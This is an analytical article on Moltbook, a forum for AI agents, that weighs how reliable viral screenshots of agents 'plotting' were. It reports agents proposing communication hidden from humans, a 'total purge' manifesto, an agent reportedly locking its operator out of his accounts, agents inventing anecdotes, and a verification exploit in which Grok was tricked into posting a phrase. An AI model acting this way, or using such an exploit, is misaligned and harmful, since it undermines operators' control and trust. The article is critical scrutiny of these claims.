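# How reliable were the viral accounts of emergent behavior on Moltbook?

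## What Moltbook was and how a post on it came about

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting, on behalf of a person. It works much like Reddit: members post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. Matt Schlicht, described as a technologist in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026), opened the site on 28 January 2026. Schlicht said he had written none of the code and had directed an AI assistant to build it. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026.

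Within days of the launch, leading AI commentators and the world press had seen screenshots of agents plotting against people, founding a religion and looking for a private language. Others soon reported that many of the screenshots were inventions, advertising or the work of humans. Both sides were making claims about where particular posts came from, and judging those claims requires knowing how a post gets onto the site.

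People could read Moltbook but not post on it. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) recorded the homepage on 30 January, with the line "Humans welcome to observe" and separate buttons for humans and agents. Its counter showed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments, so at least nine in ten registered agents had not yet written a post.

### Joining and posting

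Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. An agent's operator is the person who sets it up, owns its account and can instruct it at any time. Operators typically install OpenClaw on a computer, connect it to a messaging app and choose a language model for it, such as Claude or GPT.

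The model carries nothing over from one session to the next. An agent seems like a continuing character because OpenClaw gives the model a few plain text files each time it runs. According to Lewis (2026) in *Autoreflection*, SOUL.md describes the agent's characteristics, MEMORY.md holds a compressed history, and HEARTBEAT.md governs what happens when the agent wakes on its schedule. The core principles in SOUL.md include "have opinions" (*How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, 2026). An operator can rewrite that file in any way.

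Agents get particular abilities from further files called skills. The Moltbook skill is SKILL.md, a page of instructions on the Moltbook site, and joining begins when the operator sends the agent a link to it. An early version survives as ClawHub's *Moltbook*, an entry in a public registry of OpenClaw skills. In that version, the agent sends Moltbook a name and a short description, and the server returns a "claim" link and an API key, in effect a password for programs. The agent passes the link to its operator, who posts a verification tweet, and the account goes live. A later copy of the file, ClawHub's *moltbook*, adds an email check before the tweet. This process establishes that somebody with an X account vouches for the agent, but not who writes the posts.

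To post, a program sends the server a short request containing the key, the name of a submolt, a title and some text. The site has no box for agents to type in. Anyone who holds the key can copy the full request from SKILL.md and send it from a terminal window, although The Independent took this way of posting to mean that humans could not participate directly. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI. Moltbook at first did not check whether a person or a program was posting, but later in February it added a puzzle meant to screen out humans.

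### One heartbeat

In a hypothetical example, an agent named Pincer is running on its operator Dana's old laptop at three in the morning while Dana is asleep.

OpenClaw agents have a heartbeat, a scheduled wake-up at which they can act without a fresh instruction. At each heartbeat, the scheduler sends the model a stock message, whose wording *MacAgentBench* (2026) reproduces: read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. When nothing does, that reply may be all that happens.

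But Pincer's HEARTBEAT.md has an entry about Moltbook, which Pincer added when it joined, following an instruction in SKILL.md. Under that entry, the agent should fetch a checklist from moltbook.com and follow it if at least four hours have passed since its last visit. Five hours have passed, so the check is due. Glama's *Moltbook*, a summary in a directory of agent tools, lists the steps in order: check for a new version of the skill, confirm that the account has an owner, look at private messages, read the feed, consider posting if about a day has passed since the last post, then explore, upvote and comment.

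The feed arrives as text and joins SOUL.md, the memory file and the checklist in the model's context, which is all the text the model can take into account at that moment. The model "decides" to post when it continues from this material by generating a posting request instead of moving on to the next item. Tonight several popular posts are about chores that agents do overnight, and Pincer's model writes, "My human sleeps eight hours a night. Think what we could organize in that time." OpenClaw sends the request, Pincer records the time of the visit, and the session ends. Dana may see the post at breakfast, but she may also never see it.

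That post is autonomous because the agent chose its topic and wording at a scheduled wake-up, with no specific human request. A real session looks much the same. In a public log from ChatBotKit, which hosts agents on its own software, an agent read a thread, upvoted four popular posts and then wrote its own, titled in part "I do not have a SOUL.md. I have a vibe." According to the log, the post riffed on the conversation about SOUL.md that was dominating the feed.

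Nobody asked Pincer to post that night, but posting was on Moltbook's checklist. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) tested how far such instructions drive activity by using archived versions of the site's files to compare what agents did before and after each change. Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only four days of data after the change and the site's volume already fluctuated widely. The same revision made upvoting an explicit step, but the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The platform set agents up to visit and post while their operators sleep, so the fact that they do so needs no further explanation.

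Sources disagree about how often the heartbeat comes. Schlicht said in the first days that agents check Moltbook about every 30 minutes, while SKILL.md at that time had "every 4+ hours". Part of the confusion comes from mixing up two intervals. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, OpenClaw's own scheduler runs every 30 minutes by default, and the four hours were a separate condition for visiting Moltbook. They also found that Moltbook changed its interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. That explains why later descriptions give the shorter figure, but Schlicht's statement came before the change. Perhaps he had the OpenClaw default in mind.

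Operators don't have to follow either number. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) woke its agents every 20 minutes and replaced the checklist with its own seven-step version. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a study by Eziz, which found that actual posting did not reliably follow the four-hour rhythm.

### Seven routes to the same words

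Suppose a screenshot of Pincer's sentence about the sleeping human spreads online. It could have come about through the heartbeat or in at least six other ways. Those other ways matter because people offered such screenshots as examples of emergent behavior, which is behavior that arises from the agents and their interaction without a person requesting it or the platform suggesting it.

| Route | What happened (invented) | Emergent? |
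|---|---|---|
| Image of a post that never existed | Someone types the sentence into a mock-up of a Moltbook page and shares the picture. Pincer posted nothing. | No |
| Text a human sent directly | Dana takes Pincer's API key and sends the sentence from a terminal. | No |
| Text the agent posted on orders | Dana messages Pincer: "Post this, word for word." | No |
| Topic the operator requested | Dana messages Pincer: "Write something creepy about what agents do at night." | No. The model found the words, but the idea was Dana's. |
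| Persona in SOUL.md | Weeks ago Dana wrote "You resent your human and long to be free." Pincer posts at a heartbeat, with no new request. | No, since the persona already contains the theme |
| Theme suggested by SKILL.md | SOUL.md is bland. Pincer's model takes up the file's suggestion to start discussions about AI topics. | No, as far as the theme goes |
| Free choice by the agent | Nothing in Pincer's files or messages points to the subject. The model arrives at it after reading the feed. | Yes |

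A reader can sometimes rule out the mock-up by finding the post on the site. The other six routes can leave the same account name, time and text there. The evidence that would distinguish them is on Dana's laptop. As *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes, SOUL.md and the other configuration files are on the private machines where agents run, and nobody can read them from Moltbook. The same is true of an operator's requests to the agent. Such requests were an ordinary use of the site. A section of SKILL.md headed "Your Human Can Ask Anytime" gives "Post about what we did today" as an example, and the agent is supposed to comply without waiting for a heartbeat.

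In *Best Of Moltbook*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed that human prompting varied widely, from "post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy verbatim. He gave two reasons for thinking that humans were not dictating everything. Comments were arriving too fast for people to have written them all, and when he sent his own agent to the site, it produced comments much like the rest. These are good reasons when applied to the comments as a whole, but they are very weak evidence about any single post, especially one that people picked out because it was startling. Alexander warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human. The speed of the comments also can't show whether an agent was left to itself or following a standing instruction about what to write.

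People can reasonably disagree about the persona and SKILL.md rows. Some personas amount to a script. Fred_OC, an agent quoted by The Independent, announced a "mandate" to generate revenue and automate everything, then dismissed other agents' existential crises in the same businesslike tone. If Fred's operator wrote that mandate, the attitude is the operator's too. Other personas may leave more to the agent. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent whose jobs included reminding an Indonesian family to pray, and which told another agent that, under Islamic jurisprudence, its supposed sister probably counted as real kin. If its files contain only the prayer schedule, no person asked for that ruling and the platform did not suggest it, so it would be emergent in a small way, but outsiders can't check the files.

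SKILL.md also suggested subjects to post about. Its closing list of ideas includes "Start discussions about AI topics", its example of a new community is "aithoughts", for agents "to share musings", and one of its sample searches is "What do agents think about consciousness?" An agent that posted about consciousness after reading the file had therefore been nudged toward the topic. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) attributes one of the six viral phenomena it examines to the platform's design, and reports that content in line with SKILL.md's suggestions drew 4.9 times more engagement than what Li calls organic content. If so, visitors who read the popular posts saw more of the suggested themes than they would have seen in a random sample.

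Even when an agent chooses what to post, its operator has usually had some influence on the choice. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 operators in July and August for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, and all of them had given their agents guidance or source material, some much more than others. The researchers interviewed people they could trace who had kept an agent running regularly, so these operators were probably more involved than the average person who signed up in January. Humans can also influence an agent through posts they write themselves. If Dana's neighbor typed one of the posts that Pincer read that night, Pincer's reply is still an autonomous post, but a human raised the subject.

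### Why agents write about consciousness and rebellion

Existential posts were common. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) sorted posts into six themes. The largest, consciousness and agents' identity, accounted for 30.87% of those posts, and building and debugging software was second at 21.99%.

A language model generates text by continuing what is in front of it in ways its training made likely, and the training text includes enormous amounts of forum conversation and fiction. Astral Codex Ten points out that Reddit is one of the main sources, so models should be unusually good at imitating Redditors on a site like Reddit. On Moltbook, the text in front of the model also establishes that it is an AI agent on a forum of AI agents, with humans watching. People have written stories about that situation for a century, and in many of them the machines wonder whether they are alive or turn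 on their makers. Willison, who called most of the output "slop", gave the New York Times this explanation and cited dystopian science fiction as part of what chatbots learn from.

Lewis had seen this happen on a smaller scale. In July 2024 she built a character on Butterflies, an app for making social-media bots, and had it apply existentialist philosophy to itself. Within hours the character had drifted into playing a malevolent AI bent on destroying cities with drones and malicious code. It could not write a correct "hello world", a beginner's first programming exercise, and it could only simulate acting in a world. Other bots replied on its timeline, but it did not take up what they wrote. This is one bot, on an app that required a fictional character, but it shows that a bot can talk of rebellion without picking the idea up from other bots or being able to carry it out.

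Imitation does not explain everything in the posts. Lewis argues that OpenClaw agents differ from the Butterflies character because they can describe their actual files and limits, draw conclusions from them and write the results back into their own configuration. Similarly, when Alexander asked his agent about a comment it had made on the gap between sessions, it connected the subject to the work it was doing for him at the time, debugging files for a video-game mod. So a post can follow a familiar script and also contain true details about the agent's situation. Those details make the post more convincing, but they don't make it a plan. If Pincer did arrive at its sentence unprompted, the sentence would count as emergent behavior, but it could still be an imitation of how machines talk in fiction.

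## 28 to 31 January 2026: how screenshots reached commentators and the press

Schlicht opened Moltbook on Wednesday, 28 January. By Friday, people were posting screenshots of agents' messages on X with alarmed captions, and by Saturday newspapers were attributing goals to the agents. Hardly anyone who shared the screenshots could see the agents' files or what their operators had asked them to do.

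thinc.blog's *Ominous AI post of the week* (2026) preserves several of the early captions. On 30 January an account named Vibecoding Explained announced that the agents were "going rogue" and "want privacy from humans". The next day Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, wrote that he was "a little scared" for the first time. *Welcome to Moltbook*, a compilation of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a post by Alex Reibman with 20 million views. Reibman wrote that the agents were starting to show "anti-human behavior" now that they had social media channels of their own.

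These screenshots were not typical of the site's posts. The site already held more than 3,000 posts that Friday, so anyone looking for a disturbing one had plenty to choose from. When Scott Alexander looked through the site early that morning, the most upvoted post described a routine coding task, and the second was a complaint in Chinese about forgetting things whenever the software compresses a long conversation. In a later tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, from when the site claimed more than 147,000 agents, a warning about malicious skill files came first.

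### Karpathy's two posts

Reporters kept quoting an endorsement from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. On 30 January he wrote on X that Moltbook was "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen ...". Takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI improves so fast that people may no longer be able to steer it. Karpathy added that the agents were "self-organizing" and discussing, among other things, how to speak privately.

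Karpathy was quoting an X user, valens, who had commented "it's over" when sharing an agent's request for end-to-end encrypted spaces where "nobody (not the server, not even the humans)" could read what agents said to one another unless they chose to share it. The agent account behind the request, eudaemon_0, replied to Karpathy on X that the screenshots had misled people. According to the reply, the encryption would keep third parties out of the agent's conversations with its operator, who could read everything it wrote. An outsider can't tell whether the agent or the operator wrote the reply, and people soon disputed the origin of the request itself.

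In Karpathy's post, the word "self-organizing" amounted to a claim of emergent behavior, and there was already some evidence against it. Schlicht had told The Verge, for *There's a social network for AI agents, and it's getting weird*, that a bot would most likely learn of the site through a message from its human. Once there, the bot had a checklist from Moltbook to follow. But the phrase spread without this background. *36,000 AI Agents Are Now Speedrunning Civilization*, an early forum post, repeated Karpathy's words above a list of striking titles, including "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" Blockchain News' *Latest Analysis*, whose headline misdated the events to 2024, went further. It called the agents' activity groundbreaking and said the bots were forming their own social structures.

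Karpathy published a longer statement late that Friday, according to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another* (Ma, 2026). People had accused him of overhyping Moltbook, and he agreed with much of the criticism. He described the site as "a dumpster fire" of spam, scams, slop and attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions. He wrote that many of the posts and comments were explicitly prompted or fake, to turn attention into advertising revenue. He added that people had set language models talking to each other in a loop before. He advised against running the software, which he had tried only on an isolated system. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying of that test that "even then I was scared".

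He was still interested because, he argued, so many capable agents (150,000 by his figure) had never before shared one lasting place to write, each with its own context, data, knowledge and tools. He thought that people who dismissed the site were judging its current state rather than its trajectory. As such networks grew, he expected their indirect effects to be very hard to anticipate. The possibilities he listed included text that spreads between agents like a virus, better techniques for breaking models' safety rules, large numbers of agents acting together like hijacked computers, and delusions in both agents and people. He did not know whether a coordinated "skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, was on the way, but he was certain about the security problems. He concluded that he might be overhyping what people could see that day, but not large networks of autonomous agents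 in principle.

This argument holds even if every screenshot was fake, because it is about the number of connected agents and what they might do later. But it relies on Karpathy's figure of 150,000, which counted registrations, and few registered agents had posted when Willison looked at the site that day. Some of the others may have been reading, but the number exchanging messages was probably much smaller than 150,000.

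Landymore's *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans* presented the statement as Karpathy walking back his remarks. Karpathy did walk back his remarks about the posts, but he restated his claim about the network.

### Musk and Johnson

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops language models, wrote much less. On Friday Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, posted "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah". On Saturday, Musk replied to Karpathy, "Just the very early stages of the singularity." The singularity usually means a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and keeps improving itself. By Ma's dating, Karpathy had already published his longer statement by then.

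The headline on Ma's article described the remark as a warning. In his next sentence, Musk said that people currently use far less than a billionth of the Sun's power. He did not refer to any particular post in either sentence or explain what on Moltbook had persuaded him, so the remark is evidence only of what he thought.

According to Landymore, Bryan Johnson, a technology investor known for trying to extend his own life, posted a screenshot of "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", in which an agent called humans a "plague", and described it as "terrifying". The manifesto did appear on Moltbook, posted by an account named "evil" that had joined on 30 January. nextpit describes it as a four-step plan for human extinction.

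The replies made the thread less alarming than the screenshot. nextpit found that some agents agreed with the manifesto, but most dismissed it or answered incoherently, and one told "evil" that it was "giving edgy teenager energy". If the manifesto is evidence of what agents on Moltbook thought, then the replies are too. Johnson's screenshot also could not show what instructions "evil" had. Its operator may well have written a persona to match the name, though the name alone does not prove it.

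### The first press reports

Some early articles repeated Moltbook's description of itself as fact. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 30 January that humans were not allowed to participate and that "only the autonomous units themselves can post and reply". The second statement was false at the time, because anyone with an agent's key could send a post from a terminal.

The New York Post's report of 31 January, which Awesome Capital's *Moltbook is new social media platform exclusively for AI* (2026) reproduces, opened with bots "ready to delete humanity". It quoted the "total purge" manifesto at length as the view of its agent author and noted that the agent "evil" had written two of the most liked posts on the site. It then quoted Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who predicted, "This will not end well". Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor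 who studies AI, had written on X that Moltbook gave many AIs a shared fictional context, and that it would be hard to separate "real" material from role-play. The report included this caution only near the end, but if Mollick was right, readers needed it before the manifesto.

Axios' *No humans needed*, also from 31 January, included a "Reality check" paragraph explaining that the agents were "human-built and human-directed" and were no proof of superintelligence. This was a fair caveat about how clever the agents were, but the article did not address whether agents had written the posts it quoted. It cited Forbes for the new religion and The Verge for the agents' conversations. It also invited readers to imagine their agent comparing notes with others on a "private social network", although anyone could read Moltbook. It included Karpathy's first post but not his second.

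Doubts about authorship became more prominent on Monday, 2 February. Tech Brew (2026) pointed to large numbers of identically worded messages, which looked more like coordinated spam or human nudging than independent writing. It also cited posts that appeared to be marketing ordered by humans. The headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* included both the claim that a social network "threatens a 'total purge' of humanity" and the caveat "but some experts say it's a hoax". Ma warned in one sentence that people might have written or prompted the most sensational posts.

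A headline could lose its caution as people passed it along, just as a post could lose its replies. On 3 February, Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, complained of breathless coverage and quoted a "normally sober science website" on the total purge. The quoted words match the first half of Live Science's headline. Unless the site added the more cautious second half later, Kahn left it out, although it supported his view.

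### What Scott Alexander checked

*Best Of Moltbook* appeared on 30 January, before most of this coverage. It is the best-documented early reading of the site because Alexander explained which claims he had tried to verify and where he got stuck. He had his own agent take part, and its comments resembled the others, so he concluded that the site was "not trivially made-up". His test showed that an agent could produce such comments when its operator merely asked it to take part, but not that other operators had given equally minimal instructions.

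Alexander also checked agents' claims about the outside world. One agent referred to a tweet, and he confirmed that it existed. Another, named Emma, told a story from the previous year. Alexander doubted it because the agent software was so new, and other agents doubted it too. Emma then claimed that its operator had described the same episode on r/ClaudeAI, a Reddit forum about Anthropic's models. Alexander found the comment, which was eight months old and gave the assistant's name as Emma.

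He wrote that he was baffled and asked whether the operator had suggested the post. Given the Reddit comment, the agent probably did not make up the episode for Moltbook. But the episode was older than OpenClaw, so Emma could not have been remembering a session on that software. The story could have reached the agent through a memory file, a web search or a message from its operator, and the Reddit comment is consistent with all three.

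New submolts were harder to investigate. Several were appearing each minute at half past three in the morning, too fast for people to be making them by hand. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he suspected the site's owner had set an AI to create them. Moltbook did not show who had opened a submolt, but some had welcome posts, which came from many different accounts. He concluded that the communities were real "unless the conspiracy goes really deep". The variety of accounts is reasonable evidence against a single account making everything, but one person can run several accounts.

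A person using the name rk claimed that their agent had started the religion, Crustafarianism, "while I slept", and Alexander added the claim to his article with the condition "if they're telling the truth". Mowshowitz quotes a longer version, in which rk said the agent had designed the faith, built a website and welcomed converts overnight. If so, nobody was instructing the agent at the time, but the account leaves open what rk had written in its files beforehand. By 31 January the New York Post and Axios were reporting, without Alexander's condition, that AI had created a religion.

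There was no outside evidence for other questions. When someone asked the operator of one agent whether its story was true, the operator answered, "We don't talk about it". Alexander asked his own agent whether its comments were sincere, but acknowledged that he then faced the same problem in interpreting its answer. He stopped investigating when the site became too slow to use.

N8 Programs, an X user who ran an agent on Moltbook, reported that it had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never happened. He guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on the site were untrue. Tech Brew listed a case of this kind among its reasons for doubt. If the operator was honest, the agent invented the anecdote without being asked, so the case is a reason to doubt the stories in the posts but also evidence that the agent wrote this one itself.

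Checking was much weaker for the story of an agent named u/sam_altman. Reportedly, its operator told it to "save the environment", and it then spammed the site and locked him out of his accounts until a friend unplugged the computer. Kat Woods spread the story and argued from it that AI development should pause. She had seen the spam herself, but she had only a screenshot of the post about the lockout, could not find the original, and got no reply from the operator. She found the story plausible because models had resisted deactivation in safety tests. Those tests are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but they are not evidence that it happened here. Mowshowitz guessed that it all began as a joke and got out of hand.

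He thought that most of Moltbook was real, but that the more viral an item was, the more likely it was to be fake in some sense. That fits with Alexander's findings, since ordinary comments were easy to reproduce and people had a reason to engineer startling posts.

### Who gained from the attention

The clearest financial gains were in cryptocurrency. MOLT, a memecoin (a token whose price depends almost entirely on attention), launched alongside Moltbook. Axios reported that its price rose more than 1,800% in 24 hours. Part of the rise came after Marc Andreessen, a prominent venture capitalist, followed Moltbook's account on X. *Data*, a ChainCatcher market news flash, put the token's total value at about $8.5 million before the follow and at a peak of $25 million about 20 minutes later. According to DL News' *What is Moltbook?*, the total reached $93 million before falling 75%, with a sharp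 decline on Monday, 2 February.

CoinDesk's *A Reddit-like social network for AI agents is getting weird* (2026) noted that none of these tokens had an official link to the site, but that Moltbook's X account had reportedly interacted with a second token, MOLTBOOK, and claimed fees from it. Firms that served the traders benefited whichever token people bought. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reported that trading on Clanker, a service for launching tokens, reached a record of more than $364 million on 31 January.

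People on X could also earn money from popular posts because X shared advertising revenue with them, and Karpathy was referring to this when he wrote about fakes. Developers of tools for agents had products to promote. For some people, the episode supported an argument they were already making. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI catastrophe, welcomed it as a wake-up call. These incentives are a good reason to check a startling post before believing it, but they aren't evidence of who wrote it. Similarly, a rising token price doesn't show that the token's holders invented anything.

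### The Facebook bots of 2017

Stories about machines with a secret language had misled the press before. In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The bots had no incentive to keep to normal English and drifted into a shorthand. For example, "i i can i i i everything else" meant that the bot would take three items and leave the rest. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and other reports suggested that the company had shut them down out of fear.

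Kahn reported that the researchers in 2017 wanted bots that could negotiate with people. A private shorthand was useless for that, so they changed the settings and continued the research. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Kahn that the reaction to Moltbook was the "same movie", with people again reading intention into behavior that had a mechanical explanation.

The two cases are similar mostly in how the press covered them. In 2017 the bots did develop a shorthand, because training rewarded them for successful deals. Nobody had requested it, so it was emergent behavior in a fairly strict sense, though the press was wrong about the shutdown and the motive. The Moltbook posts that caused alarm were proposals, in ordinary language, to communicate privately. Kahn points out that the models behind them had finished training and were not learning from their exchanges. OpenClaw agents could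 still save notes and reread them, but doing so did not change the model itself, whereas the 2017 training did. Like Willison, Kahn attributed the proposals to imitation, partly of Reddit users asking to talk in private messages. Batra thought the posts might be "an echo of an echo of an echo", because he suspected that the training text also contained the 2017 news stories about his own bots.

Batra could correct the 2017 story because his team had built the bots, set their goals and decided when to change them. He had no such knowledge of Moltbook, and told Kahn that it was unclear how much prompting went into specific posts.

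## 30 January to 3 February: tracing individual screenshots

A few people tried to find out where particular posts had come from. Many later articles relied on a check by Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. 9to5Mac's *'Reddit for bots' Moltbook (probably) isn't being used to plot an AI uprising* quotes his post on X, which began, "A lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake." Stewart had looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led him to people marketing AI messaging apps, and he wrote that the third showed a post that did not exist.

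One critic accused MIRI of minimizing the episode for the sake of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, Mowshowitz reasonably called the accusation bizarre, since MIRI argues that people may lose control of AI and a real plot among agents would have helped its case. Stewart told Field (2026), in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that scheming by AI was a real concern, but that Moltbook was "not a very clean experiment" for observing it.

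### Stewart's three screenshots

In *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, Brown (2026) describes three screenshots of this kind. In one, an agent proposed a language that only agents could understand, so that they could talk "without human oversight". In another, an agent asked, "Why do we communicate in English at all?" In the third, an agent suggested that bots "need private spaces" away from people.

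Stewart's findings are hard to match to these screenshots. Brown reported that the post "proposing private communication" may never have existed, but that description could fit more than one screenshot. Brown also reported that the suggestion that agents create their own language came from a bot whose owner was marketing an AI-to-AI messaging app. That suggestion could be either the proposal for an agent-only language or the question about English.

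The missing post was most likely the proposal for an agent-only language, because people on X connected the other two posts with particular agents. An agent called eudaemon_0 said it had written the request for private spaces. A post in *Welcome to Moltbook* named the operator of the agent that asked the question about English, and reported that he "didn't prompt it to ask that question". The agent reportedly insisted that it had only been looking for a more efficient language. This testimony is second-hand, and the operator had an obvious reason to give it, particularly if he was also the man with the messaging app. The available accounts don't establish whether he was.

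Stewart's finding that a famous post did not exist is also good evidence, but not proof, that someone invented the image. His announcement, as 9to5Mac quotes it, does not explain how he searched. Moltbook was hard to search that weekend, and Kat Woods had also failed to find the original of u/sam_altman's post about the lockout. Someone could also have deleted a post after taking a screenshot. Brown wrote that the post "may have never existed", whereas Kahn told Fortune's readers that it "didn't actually exist".

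9to5Mac presented Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who had been testing Moltbook's security, as agreeing with Stewart. O'Reilly suspected that people had scripted some of the most viral posts, but he told Field that he had not yet investigated this. He said it would be "close to impossible to measure" because the site received only a request, with no record of what had generated it.

### Eudaemon_0 and the post Karpathy shared

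The post that Karpathy shared on 30 January was almost certainly a thread called "Your private conversations shouldn't be public Infrastructure". The Blaze's *AI chatbots are creating private spaces where 'our humans' can't see what they discuss* (2026) quotes the thread at length, including the phrase "not the server, not even the humans", which Karpathy's source had also picked out. The thread's passage about performing for "our humans, the platform" and anyone watching the feed also appears in the text that Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026) attributes to Karpathy's screenshot.

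In full, the thread reads much more like an advertisement than the screenshot did. It describes a problem (every meaningful conversation on Moltbook is public), offers encrypted messaging between agents as the solution, and recommends it to anyone who cares about "persistence, backup, private coordination". Then it tells readers to "check it out" and asks who is interested. An agent named Pablo made a similar proposal, and the replies The Blaze found under it were not very conspiratorial. An agent called Pumpkin asked, "Do we need to hide?", and one called Lemonade objected that people could decode anything agents could.

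Eudaemon_0 replied to Karpathy on X that it had written the post, and named its operator, @calco_io, and an app called ClaudeConnect. Scott Alexander reported in his second article on the site, *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, that the operator had created the messaging app the agent was promoting. This reassured Alexander, who thought the story was less about rebellion than about "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human puppeteering.

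This connection gives the operator a motive, but it doesn't show who wrote the thread. He could have written and posted it himself, or told the agent to advertise his app. If the agent had been helping him with the app, it would also have had notes about it in its memory files, and might well have brought it up at a heartbeat without being asked. Each of these would produce an enthusiastic post about encrypted messaging from the same account.

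Some evidence suggests that a model wrote much of what the account posted. Eudaemon_0 had picked up the Islamic idea of *ikhlas*, roughly sincerity of intention, from AI-Noon, an agent whose operator used it for reminders of prayer times. It then mentioned *ikhlas* so often that Alexander called it a monomania. He guessed that Claude Connect kept messages from other agents permanently in the model's context, which would explain the repetition. A person writing advertisements by hand would have little reason to keep mentioning *ikhlas*. But this is only evidence about the account's general habits, and the operator could still have dictated the one post that became famous.

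An X user named CalCo, presumably the operator, wrote that his agent had become frustrated when it couldn't get into Moltbook, and had signed in to Twitter and messaged Schlicht. If that's true, the agent could also have written to Karpathy by itself. But the reply to Karpathy credits the account's rise to the top of Moltbook's leaderboard to "working with my human every step of the way". That sounds like a joint project, although an account promoting a product for people and their agents would naturally describe its success this way.

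The reply also fits badly with the thread. It promised the people involved "full visibility", whereas the thread had offered agents conversations closed even to humans. The thread may have exaggerated what the app did, or the reply may have been damage control after the screenshots frightened people. Either way, the reply is poor evidence of what the thread originally meant.

This was probably one of Stewart's three screenshots. It went viral, it was about private communication, and it fits Brown's description of the request for private spaces. The agent's operator also had a messaging app to promote. But Brown, Field and 9to5Mac do not name eudaemon_0 or Karpathy's screenshot when they describe Stewart's check, so their accounts do not confirm the match.

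If the post was one of the three, Stewart had found only a marketing connection between the operator and an app, which does not establish that the post was fake or that a human wrote it. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* nevertheless said that the screenshots Karpathy was quoting "turned out to be fake". Business Today, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post.

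Who wrote the post matters less to the question of emergent behavior than these arguments suggest. Even if eudaemon_0 chose the topic and every word at a heartbeat, a private messaging service for agents was already its operator's project. That app is a much simpler explanation for the topic than the one people had taken from the post, that agents left to themselves were starting to want privacy.

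### A credit card, a lockout and a CAPTCHA

In another viral story, an agent published its owner's credit card details. Platformer listed it among the popular posts that "turned out to be fake". The Hans India's *Moltbook's 'AI Uprising' Buzz Debunked* describes the story a little differently, as a bot claiming to have taken over a credit card, and reports that users noticed the card number was invalid.

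The article does not explain how they could tell, but anyone can test a card number with simple arithmetic. The last digit is a check digit that depends on the others, and about nine in ten random numbers fail the test. An invalid number means that the post did not expose a working card, but it does not show who made the number up. A person inventing a scandal might type random digits, but a language model writing a story about revenge on its owner could easily produce a false number too. N8 Programs' agent had invented a whole conversation with its operator without being asked. Neither article establishes whether the card post was ever on Moltbook.

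The Hans India also reported that a Yahoo screenshot, shared as proof that a bot had locked its owner out of his accounts, had been circulating online for years. The article does not name the agent, but the story closely resembles that of u/sam_altman, whose operator, according to Woods, appealed to Yahoo for help. That agent certainly existed. Alexander also saw its spam and guessed that it was there "purely for love of chaos". Because the screenshot is old, it is not evidence of the lockout, and the people who circulated it are less believable. The lockout could still have happened, since someone who really had lost access might illustrate the story with an old image.

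On 30 January, an X user called bayes wrote that the "molties", meaning Moltbook's agents, were adding a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to tell people from programs) that required 10,000 clicks in less than a second. The post got more than 12,000 likes in three days. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, classifies it as a meme, and Mowshowitz put it in the humor section of his compilation. The test would have made little sense anyway, because agents have no button to click.

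Platformer listed the joke with the credit card and described it as "purporting to show" a real CAPTCHA. Some readers probably took it literally, but there is no sign that bayes meant them to. Moltbook introduced its real puzzle for screening out humans later in February, and the joke is not evidence that agents were involved in that puzzle.

### The false Grok and the king of Moltbook

An account named "Grok", after the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted what Alexander called a surprisingly deep and tender piece about its love for Musk. Alexander thought it was "obviously fake", mainly because Grok did not have the software that lets an agent post on Moltbook. But the account had passed verification, so the real Grok account on X had apparently vouched for it. Somebody eventually admitted to using "an exploit".

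O'Reilly explained to Field how such an exploit works. He registered an agent called Grok-1, then talked to the real Grok on X and tricked it into posting Moltbook's verification phrase. Because the phrase came from Grok's X account, Moltbook linked that account to O'Reilly's agent. "Now I have control over the Grok account on Moltbook," he told Field.

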